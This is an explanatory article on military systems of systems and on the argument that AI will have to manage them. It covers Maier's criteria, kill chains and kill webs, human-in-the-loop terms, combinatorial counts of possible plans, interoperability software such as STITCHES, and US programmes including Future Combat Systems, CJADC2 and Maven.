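# Military systems of systems and the argument that AI must manage them

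## What a military system of systems is

A military system of systems is a force of separately built and run units, linked so that together they can do what none can do alone. The units, or elements, can be radars, drones, ships, missile batteries or command posts. Air defence is the standard example. A radar station, a fighter squadron and a missile battery each have their own crews and uses, and a communications network lets the battery fire at an aircraft that only the radar has detected.

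Armed forces have shared data in this way for decades. Strategists now propose to link many more elements, of more kinds, and to recombine them during a battle. Some argue that people will be unable to direct such forces, and that AI will have to assign the elements and plan their actions. In its weaker form, the argument is that commanders will need AI to help them assign units and plan. The stronger form is that AI will have to run these forces in ways that people cannot effectively supervise. One can accept the weaker claim without the stronger, and much of the evidence bears on only one of them.

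### Maier's two criteria

In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, the engineer Mark Maier (1998) proposed two criteria that a system of systems must meet. Operational independence means that each component can still do useful work if the whole is taken apart. Managerial independence means that the components actually do operate on their own. Different organisations acquire them, and they continue to serve their own purposes after joining the whole. Neither complexity nor distance between the parts is a criterion. Maier argued that the term needed this stricter meaning because, taken literally, it covers almost anything, even a personal computer, whose disk drive, screen and processor are all systems.

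SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in an online reference work on systems engineering, lists three further features that usually come with the two criteria. The parts tend to be spread out geographically. The whole develops gradually, because its parts are added, changed and retired on separate schedules. The whole also shows emergent behaviour, which comes from the parts interacting and which no part has alone. Designers intend some of this behaviour. For example, an air-defence network can switch its radars on and off selectively, which makes any single radar hard to target. Other emergent behaviour is unexpected, because engineers cannot test every combination of what the parts might do.

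By these criteria, an aircraft carrier with its own radars and defensive missiles is a complex system but not a system of systems. The navy bought the radars and launchers for the ship, one captain commands them, and they would do nothing useful without the ship's power and crew. The aircraft are harder to classify because a squadron can also fly from an airfield ashore, so a carrier with its squadrons and escorts starts to look like a system of systems. A joint air-defence network meets both criteria. Separate programme offices buy its components and separate units run them, sometimes in different services, and Maier notes that such networks have fallback modes down to an anti-aircraft gunner with binoculars.

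Whether an air-defence network counts as a system of systems depends on how it is managed as well as on its hardware. Maier would not call it one if a single authority bought and ran all of it and removed the redundancy that let the parts work alone. He also argues that a system of systems always costs more than a system built only for the joint purpose, because the parts duplicate one another's abilities. The extra money pays for parts that can keep fighting when the network is broken up. A tightly centralised network can choose the best weapon based on the whole battle, but it can be overwhelmed by too much information or disabled by an attack on its command centre. A looser network is somewhat less efficient but harder to disable.

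### Who can give orders to the parts

Maier distinguished three types of system of systems by how much power the centre has. The US Department of Defense's *Systems Engineering Guide for Systems of Systems* (2008) added a fourth, the acknowledged type, which fitted most of the military programmes the department had surveyed.

| Type | Who manages the whole | Power over the parts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
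| Directed | A central manager, for a set purpose | The parts can work alone but normally follow the centre's orders | Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme built around one network |
| Acknowledged | A named manager with objectives and money | The manager has to negotiate, since the owners of the parts keep their own aims and budgets | The US Navy's programme for shared control of air-defence missiles |
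| Collaborative | The main participants, by agreement | Nobody can compel a member, though the others can refuse it service | The Internet |
| Virtual | Nobody | There is no centre to give an order | The World Wide Web |

These types describe who has power over budgets, designs and upgrades, which is separate from who commands in battle. Suppose an air force owns a radar aircraft, a navy owns a destroyer, and both belong to an acknowledged system of systems. In wartime, a joint commander may well be able to order the aircraft's crew to watch the sea around the destroyer, but could not quickly supply a data link that the air force had declined to buy three years earlier.

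Maier thought that misclassifying a system of systems did real damage. Builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will have less control than they think, and will count on cooperation that does not reliably come. He classed most air-defence networks as directed, but warned that central control weakens as a network crosses the boundaries between services. SEBoK notes that most actual cases mix several types and shift over time. According to George Mason University's *Update to the Department of Defense Systems Engineering Guide*, the 2008 guide has fallen out of step with newer technical work, and its revision began in 2025. The four types remain in general use and appear in an international standard.

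### How the military idea developed

Admiral William Owens gave the idea its best-known American statement in *The Emerging U.S. System-of-Systems* (1996), while he was vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He added the idea of treating many separate purchases as one capability, and complained that planners saw the individual purchases more clearly than the whole they were creating. *The Emerging Joint System of Systems* (Manthorpe, 1996) described the vision as linking surveillance and command networks with precision-guided weapons. The strategist Edward Luttwak disputes that the idea was new. He says Owens renamed the "Reconnaissance-Strike System" of Marshal Ogarkov, the Soviet chief of staff, who had the concept but lacked the computers.

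In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka published an article on network-centric warfare, which added the claim that shared information is itself a source of combat power. In a reply, *War Isn't A Rational Business*, US Marine colonel Hammes read them as predicting that enemies would be so outmatched that they would have to submit. He also objected to the business studies they relied on.

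Mosaic Warfare, which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began to promote in 2017, added composability, meaning that planners would replace some large, expensive, multi-purpose units with many smaller ones that commanders can combine and recombine for each task. *Mosaic Warfare* (Clark, Patt and Schramm, 2020), a study that DARPA paid for, sets out the case at length. Clark and colleagues criticise network-centric warfare for centralising decisions and for assuming that a commander will see clearly and be able to talk to everyone. They expect an enemy such as China, whose own system of systems targets weak points in US forces, to jam the links. The charge of centralising is a little unfair, since Cebrowski and Garstka also hoped that well-informed units would coordinate among themselves. But the two concepts do differ in their assumptions about communications, which is part of why Clark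 and colleagues would leave command to people and hand much of control to machines.

### The basic terms, followed through one engagement

Soldiers usually mention command and control together, but they are two different activities. Command means deciding what a force should achieve, with what priority and at what risk. Control means directing particular units to carry that out. When destroyers escort a transport ship, an admiral who orders them to protect the transport first and to hold fire on unidentified aircraft is exercising command. An officer who tells one destroyer to fire two interceptors at a particular incoming missile is exercising control.

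Now suppose that an anti-ship missile is flying towards the two ships, five metres above the sea, at 300 metres a second. The destroyer's radar stands 20 metres above the water, and the curve of the Earth hides the missile until it comes close. A common approximation for the horizon limit on a radar is

d ≈ 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the distance in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the target in metres. For the destroyer this gives about 28 kilometres, which leaves roughly 90 seconds before impact. For a radar aircraft at 8,000 metres the horizon is nearly 380 kilometres away. If the aircraft detects the missile when it is still 150 kilometres from the destroyer, the crew has a little over eight minutes. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a ship would want to rely on another unit's radar at all.

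A kill chain is the sequence of detecting a target, deciding whether to strike, striking and checking the result. *Systems-of-Systems Network Engineering* (Bath and Miller, 2012) divides an engagement into three phases: finding and identifying the target, making the decision, and controlling the weapon. Checking the result comes after these phases.

The aircraft's radar receives a series of echoes, and software turns them into a track, a running estimate of where an object is and where it is heading. A person or machine then has to identify the object. Bath and Miller list the ways this can go wrong. The radar may report a target that is not there, causing the ship to waste an interceptor. The crew may mistake a friendly or neutral aircraft for an enemy and kill the people aboard. Or they may mistake the missile for something harmless and lose the chance to shoot it down.

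The aircraft sends its track to the destroyer, and both units need to use the same track number for the same object. The destroyer's crew may fire twice as many shots as they need to if one missile appears on their screens as two, and may fail to fire at a missile if two appear as one. Sommerer (2012) uses building a common track picture across many units and sensors as a leading example of systems-of-systems engineering.

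The officer in charge of air defence can now compare courses of action, which are proposed plans that set out which units do what, where, when and how. The destroyer could fire two interceptors immediately, using the aircraft's data. It could wait until its own radar detects the missile, which would give it better data but leave very little time. Another escort could fire instead, or the ships could launch decoys.

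Suppose the officer fires using the aircraft's data. An interceptor with its own small radar can find the missile in the last few seconds, but only if the aircraft's track has brought the interceptor close enough. If the aircraft's estimate of its own heading is wrong by a tenth of a degree, a target 100 kilometres away will appear about 175 metres out of place. A report that is one second old puts the missile 300 metres behind its true position, unless the destroyer's software uses the exact time of the measurement to correct for the delay. Both units must also use the same model of the Earth's shape. This is why Bath and Miller argue that a shared message format is not enough. Engineers also have to match the internal assumptions and the accuracy of the equipment at both ends.

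After the attempted interception, the aircraft's crew checks whether the missile's track has ended. If the missile is still flying, the officer has to decide again, and the early warning may have left time for another shot.

So far this is a chain, with one radar and one ship. It becomes part of a kill web when many different elements can fill each role, so that a second aircraft, a shore radar or another escort could take over if the first failed. Engineers call the ideal "any sensor, any shooter", where physics allows. Networking alone does not achieve this, because designers have traditionally tuned each weapon to one particular sensor, often on the same ship. This gives very good performance but makes it hard to use data from other sensors. The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, which shares radar data between ships and aircraft for this purpose, started in 1988 and reached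 operational evaluation in 2001, with more than ten units networked. In 2012 Bath and Miller still thought that a network joining every sensor and weapon was many decades off, although they expected many tactical uses much sooner.

Unlike the kill chain, which follows a target, the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop follows the people who are fighting. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a contest between opponents who each observe events, orient by working out what the events mean, decide, and act. The situation has then changed, and they begin again. A side that completes the loop faster, or that confuses the other's picture of events, leaves its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. On the destroyer, receiving the track is observing, and recognising that the missile is heading for the transport, not the escort, is orienting. Clark and colleagues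 want US forces to speed up their own decisions and make the enemy's slower and worse.

A human is in the loop if the machine cannot act until a person approves, as when an interceptor stays in its launcher until an officer gives the order. A human is on the loop if the machine will act by itself unless a person stops it, and out of the loop if the machine acts and nobody can intervene. These terms apply to particular decisions. The officer on the destroyer may be in the loop for firing, but software has already chosen which of the escorts should fire, at which track and with how many interceptors, and has shown the officer only that option when the missile is 28 kilometres away.

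## The argument that people will not be able to manage such forces

The officer on the destroyer faced one missile and had only a few ships to choose from, yet software had already narrowed the choice to one option. Strategists who doubt that people can manage larger forces have in mind hundreds of elements and many targets at once. They seldom set out their reasoning in steps, but it comes down to five premises:

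1. Armed forces are splitting into more elements, of more kinds, and linking them.
2. The possible combinations grow faster than the number of elements.
3. Human attention does not grow with them.
4. Opponents leave little time to decide.
5. Software can do the managing.

Money is one reason to expect more kinds of element. Clark, in *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, points out that the US military cannot afford to split into a larger number of equally capable units. If every small unit carried air defences and long-range weapons, there would be too few units, and if none did, the force would lack those weapons. He therefore expects a few large, multi-purpose units and many small, specialised ones. Somebody has to pair a specialised element, such as a drone that carries only a radar, with others that have what it lacks, such as a weapon. Doubling the number of sensors and weapons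 from ten of each to twenty raises the number of possible pairs from 100 to 400.

Commanders then have more to decide and less time to do it. Johnson's *A Systems Approach to Battle Management Aids* describes how this overwhelms people in naval and joint operations. Threats of different types arrive together, reaction times shrink, and decisions affect one another because several missions need the same ships and sensors. An officer could make the problem manageable by considering only one ship and one threat, but that would give up the benefit of linking the force. Clark expects overloaded staffs to fall back on doctrine and habit, and so to produce plans that an enemy can predict.

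Clark wants software not only to pair weapons with targets but also to propose plans that no doctrine contains and estimate how each would fare against the enemy's possible responses. In 2021 he thought this technology was emerging from programmes for narrower missions, such as air-to-air combat and missile defence.

Even if all the premises about people are true, they establish only a shortage of human attention. Armed forces could respond without AI, for instance by buying fewer kinds of element, fixing the pairings in advance or training more planners. Clark considers something like the last option. US special operations forces already consist mostly of small, specialised units, but he thinks extending their way of training and planning to the whole military would cost too much and take too long. The case for AI help therefore depends partly on cost.

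### What the stronger claim adds

At most, the five premises support the weaker claim, that commanders will need AI help. The stronger claim, that AI will have to run these forces beyond effective human supervision, needs a further premise:

6. People cannot supervise such a force even by setting its aims, fixing its limits and reviewing what it has done.

Suppose the officer on the destroyer no longer approves each shot. Before the ships sail, the admiral instructs the software to protect the transport first, forbids it to fire at anything transmitting a civilian signal, and caps the number of interceptors it may use in an hour. After each engagement, the staff study the record and tighten the limits if necessary. The crew may not know at the time why the software chose one escort over another. People are still supervising the software as long as the limits hold and the staff find mistakes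 before they do too much damage.

The stronger claim is true only if this arrangement also fails. It could fail because officers cannot state their aims precisely enough. It could also fail because thousands of actions that each stay within the limits add up to an escalation that nobody wanted, and the review comes too late to prevent it.

Speed alone does not show that human supervision would fail. Johnson reserves full automation partly for situations when people have too little time to react, but still has them monitor the machine and override it when necessary. Someone who has no time to choose a shot will usually have no time to veto it. In those situations people have to do most of their supervising before or after the event, and the dispute is over whether that is enough.

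Some of the people who doubt human supervision want less automation. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "on the loop" oversight collapses under realistic conditions. People trust the machine too readily (automation bias) and have too little time to check it, so their supervision becomes rubber-stamping. The group calls for certification. Its argument is mainly about people watching machines in real time, so it only partly supports the sixth premise. But it shows that one can doubt human supervision without concluding that AI must take over. To reach that conclusion, an advocate also needs to argue that a country that refuses to build such a force will lose to one that builds it.

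### Who has held which claim

Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, gave an early and blunt version of the stronger claim in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001). He predicted that weapons would become so fast, small and numerous that battles would be too complex for humans to direct. He argued that people had until recently fought in "human space", where they could see and hear their enemies. Radar had begun to change that, and the navy's Phalanx gun had gone further because it could search for incoming missiles, track them and fire without a person directing it.

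According to an *Aviation Week* report that I. M. Esperto (2001) copied to a pilots' forum, Adams acknowledged that the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed with him and insisted that technology could only equip the warrior, not replace him. He replied that computers were nowhere near their theoretical limits, and that the difference between a machine that assists with an attack decision and one that makes it "is a matter of programming". This is a fair description of software, but it does not explain why a navy would have to change the programming. The American Security Project classes Phalanx in its autonomous mode as having a human on the loop, so Adams's example fits the weaker claim at least as well as the stronger one.

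He also expected the weapons too soon. He cited a Senate committee's goals of making a third of deep-strike aircraft unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned within fifteen, but the US military met neither goal.

In *Battlefield Singularity*, a study of China's plans for military AI, Kania (2017) reported a similar prediction by some thinkers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), among them Chen Hanghui. They expected a "singularity" on the battlefield, a point at which human thinking can no longer keep up with the speed of decisions and the tempo of combat. Kania did not attribute this view to the PLA as a whole. She wrote that the PLA recognised the importance of people and machines working together and was probably worried about controlling the machines, although it might be less reluctant than the US military to take people out of the loop.

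Also in 2017, the retired US Marine general John Allen and the technology entrepreneur Amir Husain popularised "hyperwar", a term for fighting in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the observe-orient-decide-act loop. Simonetti and Tripodi, in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, see this prospect as a danger. They cite the Marine Corps manual's statement that a military decision is more than a mathematical computation, and they worry about mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and letting them choose how to reach it.

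"Hyperwar" and "battlefield singularity" could each express either of the two claims. Both are mainly about speed, and an army could remove people from individual decisions while leaving them in charge of aims and limits. The American analyst Paul Scharre has used both terms. In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he raised the singularity as a possibility. CNAS, the think tank where he works, was less tentative when it introduced an interview with him, *Paul Scharre on How AI Could Transform the Nature of War* (2025), by saying that "we are hurtling toward" the singularity.

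*Mosaic Warfare* (Clark et al., 2020) makes the weaker claim. Commanders choose the tasks, set priorities and constraints, and decide which forces are available, and software then proposes courses of action. In a similar Hudson Institute study, if communications broke down, command would pass to the best-connected post with a qualified person in it, even if an unstaffed post were better connected. The Hudson study also gives a practical reason for supervising the software, which is that an enemy could use feints to make a learning algorithm score bad plans as successes.

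Critics have sometimes missed this distinction. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) said US strategists were arguing that it was becoming essential to replace people with machines at senior command levels. The Mosaic Warfare study, published the same year, argued for keeping people at those levels.

Clint Hinote, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, comes closer to the stronger claim. Hinote (2024), in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, would have each commander train "command algorithms" in thousands of simulated battles and then send copies to subordinates, who could go on following the commander's intent after losing contact. He offers a division of labour as a set of hypotheses:

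| Who decides | Decisions |
|---|---|
| People | Going to war; using lethal force, and under what rules; stopping early; recognising that the algorithms are misbehaving |
| Software, with a human veto | Identifying targets; matching weapons to them |
| Software | Recognising that conditions have changed; suggesting new plans |
| Both | Choosing a strategy or tactic; adopting a new plan |

Hinote uses "command" to cover control as well, so his conclusion that people and machines will share command sounds more radical than it is. Much of what he gives to software is control, with the exception of strategy, which people and machines would share.

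He also thinks that describing people as "in" or "on" the loop leaves out their most important job. He wants them "inside the loop", correcting the algorithms while the algorithms continue to fight. In his example of a war over Taiwan, a headquarters loses contact and two subordinate posts both believe they have taken command. Each orders the same unit to fire. The unit's algorithm rejects the conflicting orders, which alerts the posts that they should return to the agreed order of seniority. A person would have to notice other errors, such as an order sending aircraft to a base that a cyberattack has disabled.

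Hinote rejects switching the software off and returning to human-only command, because the unit would become too slow. His plan therefore depends on people recognising errors in a system that must keep running. He admits that this will sometimes be hard. In a contest over the radio spectrum, for instance, people may be unable to follow the software's reasoning in time and would have to judge it by its results. If they cannot do that either, his proposal becomes the stronger claim that people cannot manage such forces.

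Other writers go further than Hinote. Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs Not Centaurs*, suspect that AI will direct teams of people in important areas of warfare, whereas most military planners imagine people directing teams of robots. This would be a great change for the soldiers, but a general could still set the AI's aims. Zweibelson, in *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged*, describes human operators "falling off the loop" when machines are more advanced, probably matching or exceeding people in every kind of thinking.

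An article in War Room (2026), an online journal of the US Army War College, describes how supervision might break down. It predicts that people under pressure to keep up with machine-speed systems will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to the AI's recommendations, change its settings without permission or even deceive the system, and so undermine the system they are supposed to improve. This is closer to the sixth premise than a general appeal to speed is, because unauthorised changes to the settings could override limits a commander has fixed in advance. It is still a prediction about behaviour, though, and stricter control of access to the settings might prevent some of that behaviour.

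Serving officers have been more cautious. In *Faster Wars, Smarter Minds* (2025), Milford Beagle, a US Army lieutenant general, contrasts the exponential growth of battlefield technology with "the finite limits of human cognition". He opens with a retired colonel's remark that the speed of warfare is outpacing human cognition, which is nearly what the Chinese thinkers Kania discusses predicted. But as his title suggests, he is interested in improving how soldiers think, and accepting that human attention is limited does not commit him to putting AI in charge of the force.

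### The main objections

In Dakota Digital Academy's *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, a veteran of Pentagon-sponsored war games argues that no technical measure alone can assure human control of AI in cyber conflict. An enemy who corrupts the software of a networked drone fleet could turn every drone against its own side at once, while a single traitorous soldier does only local damage. The writer therefore wants more people making decisions, and wants them trained to navigate, communicate and fight without computers. Anyone who holds the weaker claim could accept much of this, provided people have AI help while the network is working.

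The same writer objects that military planners have assumed the need for speed without testing it. The assumption went into doctrine and even into the war games that should have examined it. Colonel Boyd's ideas about deciding faster than the enemy made sense for fighter pilots whose aircraft were not networked, but the writer thinks planners kept favoring speed after conditions had changed. The writer does concede that speed is sometimes critical and that armed forces will then have to accept the risks of automation. The disagreement is about how many decisions require such speed. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, adds that analysts in the 1960s also expected human performance to matter much less in future combat, and regards such predictions as exaggerated.

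Another objection is that people already solve the problem of scale by delegating, so no general has to direct every soldier. If each commander directs five subordinates, six levels of commanders are enough for 5⁶ = 15,625 elements, and one more level multiplies that number by five. Mission command also saves time because subordinates need not ask permission for each step.

This is a serious objection, but delegating through those six levels requires 3,906 commanders, or one for every four elements. Clark adds that junior commanders cut off from headquarters have no planning staff to help them use unfamiliar combinations of units, and Hinote thinks that written orders convey a commander's intent badly. A hierarchy also works best when each commander's elements stay within that commander's branch, but a kill web is meant to let a weapon in one branch use a radar in another.

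## How splitting up a force multiplies the possible combinations

A modern destroyer carries its own radars, command centre and missiles, so its crew can find a target, decide to attack it and fire without outside help. Mosaic Warfare proposes splitting such platforms into simpler elements, which planners call disaggregation. In an example from Clark and colleagues, a frigate and several unmanned surface vessels replace three destroyers. One vessel might carry only a radar and another only missiles, while the commanders sail on the frigate.

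Each vessel can do less than a destroyer and depends on the others, so disaggregation is only useful if the force is also composable. But a navy can link its destroyers without splitting them up, and much of the increase in options comes from the linking.

### Why planners want simpler elements

Cost is part of the appeal. To build the force for their wargames, Clark and colleagues shifted a tenth of projected US procurement spending up to 2035 to simpler elements. This left about $100 billion after allowing for support equipment and for programmes that the Pentagon could not easily cut short. Most of the large ships and aircraft would remain in service.

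A force made up of simpler units may also survive better. An enemy who sinks a destroyer removes a radar, a command post and a store of missiles in one attack, and kills or endangers several hundred people. Because destroyers are valuable, commanders keep them close to other ships for protection, which makes the whole group easier to find. Commanders can accept losing an unmanned vessel that carries only a radar.

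Clark and colleagues also expect such a force to adapt faster. If an enemy has bought ballistic missiles to keep aircraft carriers at a distance, the US could attack with drones and with long-range missiles from submarines and unmanned vessels. Engineers can also upgrade an element with one or two functions without redesigning everything around it. Adapting quickly matters in a long war. In the bombing and submarine campaigns of the Second World War, each new Allied or German radar or navigation aid tended to stay useful for less time than the one before.

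The last reason is that the enemy would find it harder to predict what the force will do next. A small drone could be a sensor, a decoy or a communications relay, and could switch between these roles during an operation.

Splitting up a force also has disadvantages. Small elements carry less fuel, and an unmanned vessel has no crew to repair it on a long voyage. A scattered force that keeps changing shape is also hard to supply, so Clark and colleagues call for more research on the problem. They would still send destroyers to patrol a threatened sea lane for months, partly because allies and enemies know what a destroyer is for.

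### Counting the chains

Suppose that a kill chain needs one sensor, one command node and one weapon, and that all the elements are compatible. A force with s sensors, c command nodes and w weapons then has

s × c × w

possible kill chains. Three self-contained destroyers, counted as having one of each, have three chains, because each radar serves only the missiles on its own ship. If the navy links the ships fully, any radar can inform any command centre, and any command centre can order any ship to fire. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 chains.

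Suppose the frigate has six unmanned vessels with it, three with radars and three with missiles. Counting the frigate's own equipment, the group has four sensors, one command node and four weapons, which make 16 chains. That is more than the unlinked destroyers have but fewer than the linked ones. An enemy who sank the frigate would leave no chains at all, whereas sinking one of the linked destroyers would leave eight. With five radar vessels and four missile vessels, the frigate group would have 6 × 1 × 5 = 30 chains, more than the linked destroyers, but it would still depend on one command node. Clark and colleagues want to spread command more widely by giving very junior leaders software in place of a staff. Without that, splitting up the ships adds sensors and weapons but leaves command as the weak point.

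The number of possible chains rises quickly as a force grows. Ten sensors, four command nodes and 12 weapons make 480 chains from 26 elements. Doubling the number of each gives 3,840 chains, eight times as many.

The 480 chains require fewer than 480 links. Connecting every pair of the 26 elements would take 26 × 25 ÷ 2 = 325 links. If data always passes through a command node, engineers need only 88 links, 40 between sensors and command nodes and 48 between command nodes and weapons.

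Clark and colleagues turn the number of chains into a complexity score by taking its natural logarithm:

complexity score = ln (number of possible kill chains)

The three unlinked destroyers score 1.1, the same ships fully linked score 3.3, and the 26-element force scores 6.2. Multiplying the number of chains by ten adds 2.3 to the score, so forces of very different sizes fit on one scale. In the wargames, the Mosaic forces scored much higher than the traditional ones.

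The score is meant to measure how hard a force is for an enemy to predict, but it does so only roughly. Ten identical radar drones add as much to the score as ten different sensors would, yet a jammer that blinds one of the drones will probably blind them all. The score also does not distinguish a chain that will probably destroy its target from one that will probably miss. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that their games did not establish whether higher complexity made the enemy's decisions worse.

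A kill chain also deals with only one target, and the number of possible plans grows much faster when there are several. Suppose that five missiles are approaching the 26-element force, and that each of its 12 weapons can engage one of them. There are 12 × 11 × 10 × 9 × 8 = 95,040 ways to give each missile a different weapon. Sensors and command nodes can serve several targets at once, so all 40 pairings of a sensor with a command node are available for every missile. That makes 95,040 × 40⁵, or nearly ten trillion, possible plans.

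### Whether more options mean more work

Even with ten trillion possible plans, a commander can stop looking after finding a good one, and experienced people often find one quickly. Selzer (2024), in *Taking Cues From Complexity*, applies the psychologist Gary Klein's research on firefighters to military planning. The firefighters considered one course of action at a time instead of comparing a list of options. They imagined carrying each one out and moved on to another only if they thought it would not work. Selzer wants officers to plan more like this when time is short.

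Selzer acknowledges that such intuition works best in familiar conditions, and thinks algorithms may produce more reliable options when a leader has little experience and little time. Klein's findings therefore offer limited help with a kill web, because its supporters want commanders to use combinations that are new to them and to the enemy. A commander who sticks to familiar combinations needs less help but gives up some of the surprise.

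Standard procedures reduce the choices further. If the rule is that the nearest escort fires at an incoming missile, using the best available track, the officer has to choose a weapon only when the rule produces a bad result. The enemy may learn the rule, but armed forces can change their procedures between battles, and can vary them without anyone having to search all the combinations during an attack.

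Dividing the force into groups makes an even larger difference. The economist Herbert Simon explained why in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), where he described many complex systems as nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts form groups with strong interactions inside each group and weak ones between groups. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. The cubicles in one room soon reach the same temperature, while the differences between rooms last much longer. Over a short period, one can predict a cubicle's temperature while ignoring the other rooms. Over a longer period the other rooms matter, but only through their average temperatures.

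Similarly, an army brigade's staff needs to know roughly how much artillery support to expect from the division, but not what every other brigade's trucks are doing.

Suppose the 26-element force splits into two equal groups that do not share elements, each with five sensors, two command nodes and six weapons. Each group has 60 chains, so the total falls from 480 to 120. If three of the five missiles are heading for one group and two for the other, the first group has 120,000 possible plans and the second has 3,000. The two staffs can work separately, so the numbers of plans add instead of multiplying, for a total of 123,000, compared with nearly ten trillion for the undivided force.

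Dividing the elements into two groups eliminates 360 chains, all of which would have used elements from both. That is sensible when these chains are of little use, but they are valuable when tasks compete for the same scarce elements, and the division then stops working well.

For example, both groups may need the force's only radar aircraft. One wants it to watch for missiles from the north and the other from the south. Neither can settle its plan until it knows which group will have the aircraft, and the best use of the aircraft depends on both plans. If each group has 20 workable plans, a superior who wanted the best result would have to compare up to 400 pairs. A rougher solution is to give the northern group the aircraft until noon and let both staffs plan around that decision. Commanders routinely ration artillery, tankers and helicopters this way.

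Rationing shared elements becomes harder as their number grows and priorities change faster. Ten elements that could each go to either group can be allocated in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. The staffs will also keep asking for changes as elements run out of fuel, lose contact or come under attack. Hierarchy delays these changes because, as Selzer notes, orders may pass through several checkpoints before reaching the unit that has to act.

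Clark and colleagues accept part of this reasoning. They would have software divide the force into cells that can communicate internally and are small enough for one person to command. They would also keep interrelated tasks in the same cell, since separate commanders might set conflicting priorities. This is close to Simon's idea, except that the software redraws the groups during the battle. A human staff could probably draw boundaries that last a week, but would have much more trouble redrawing them every hour while the cells competed for the same tankers and radar aircraft. The counts support the weaker claim, that commanders will need AI help, mainly under those conditions. They give little support to the stronger claim, because a person could still decide which task gets priority when there are not enough elements for all of them.

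### Making the elements work together

These numbers hold only if the elements are compatible, which Clark and colleagues also assumed in their wargames. In practice, equipment from different manufacturers may use different message formats, clocks or coordinates. If each of the 26 elements had its own format, engineers would need 325 two-way translations to connect every pair. A common format would reduce this to 26, one for each element. However, Fortunato (2016) argues in *STITCHES* that agreeing on a common format takes enormous effort, and that the format is then very hard to change when technology improves.

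STITCHES, the DARPA-funded software he describes, takes translations that engineers write between neighbouring formats and chains them together to get from one format to another. In his example, a program that tracks targets gets its clock time by subtracting 17 from the sensor's time, while a display subtracts 36. Nobody has written a translation from the tracker to the display, so the software builds one by adding 17 to recover the sensor's time and then subtracting 36. For 26 elements, 25 two-way translations would be enough if they connected all the elements in one network.

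Translation between systems can lose information. A new radar that records a detailed signature of each target can replace an older one, but an older tracker will not receive the signature. Translation also cannot fix a radar that is too imprecise to guide a missile, which is the kind of mismatch Bath and Miller warned about.

Fortunato estimates that it takes days to prepare an element for STITCHES and hours to build a new combination. Messages over a finished connection took about 0.7 to 2 milliseconds in his tests, which ran on a single workstation with no network delay. The destroyer's crew, with eight minutes' warning of a missile, could therefore use any existing connection but could not wait for a new one. "Recomposing" a force during an engagement mostly means choosing among connections prepared earlier.

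The software has worked in demonstrations. C4ISRNET's *Is the Google Translate of sensor systems coming* (2018) describes a flight test in which the software passed data between a ground station and several aircraft. The US Air Force used it in a September 2020 demonstration with live aircraft, ships and air-defence batteries, according to ASDNews' *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020). The Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing then became the first unit to adopt it for operations. When the wing's commander described the work in AFCEA's *Wing Advances Key Machine-to-Machine Communications Tool*, he had trained five people and hoped to build on an earlier DARPA demonstration that joined a radio, a radar warning receiver and an air-launched weapon so that the weapon could receive new information in flight.

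### Two attempts to link a whole force

The US Army tried to build a linked force from scratch with Future Combat Systems, which entered full development in 2003. It planned 18 kinds of vehicle, drone, sensor and weapon, all joined by one network. The vehicles would be much lighter than existing tanks, because the network would warn their crews about enemies before the enemies could fire. The crews' safety therefore depended on software that did not yet exist. By 2008 the software estimate had grown from about 34 million lines of code to about 95 million. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, ended the vehicle programme in 2009, partly because he doubted that light vehicles would protect soldiers from roadside bombs. The Army cancelled all of Future Combat Systems that year, after spending roughly $18 billion. Some of the drones, sensors and network projects continued separately.

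Future Combat Systems had a single central manager and mostly new equipment. The Pentagon's current effort, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2), has neither. It is a plan to share data among existing and future systems across all the services and with allies, and it began in 2019 without "Combined" in its name. Its promoters first described it as connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter". A senior Air Force official told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, that people now largely regard this idea as unrealistic and unhelpful.

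GAO's April 2025 audit, *Defense Command and Control*, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide spending on CJADC2 or measure its progress. The services and regional commands were buying their own systems largely in isolation, and officials at several commands could not explain how their projects contributed to the whole. In many operations centres, analysts still read data from one screen and typed it into another system. The obstacles include manufacturers' proprietary interfaces and overly restrictive classification. GAO called the classification problem a significant hindrance, and the officials it interviewed did not know of anyone working on a solution. GAO lists all three of its recommendations as open.

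The same audit reports some large gains. US Central Command said that data-sharing tools from one series of experiments had increased tenfold the number of targets it could identify and act on in a day. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps processed 55 targets a day in one operation, and its officials believed that AI could raise this to 5,000. These are the users' own figures, and the 5,000 is a hope. But they suggest that linking a force also adds work by increasing the number of targets its staff must handle. A staff has about 26 minutes for each target at 55 a day but only about 17 seconds at 5,000, even if every target has only one sensible kill chain.

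Much of the money now goes to the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines data from many sources on a digital map. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026), the Pentagon planned to spend about $103 million on the programme that funds Maven in fiscal 2025 and $240 million in 2026, and has asked for more than $2 billion for 2027. In its budget documents, the Pentagon says it aims to move beyond "fragmented deployments". A Pentagon memo of March 2026 put AI-enabled decision-making at the centre of the plan to link sensors and shooters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

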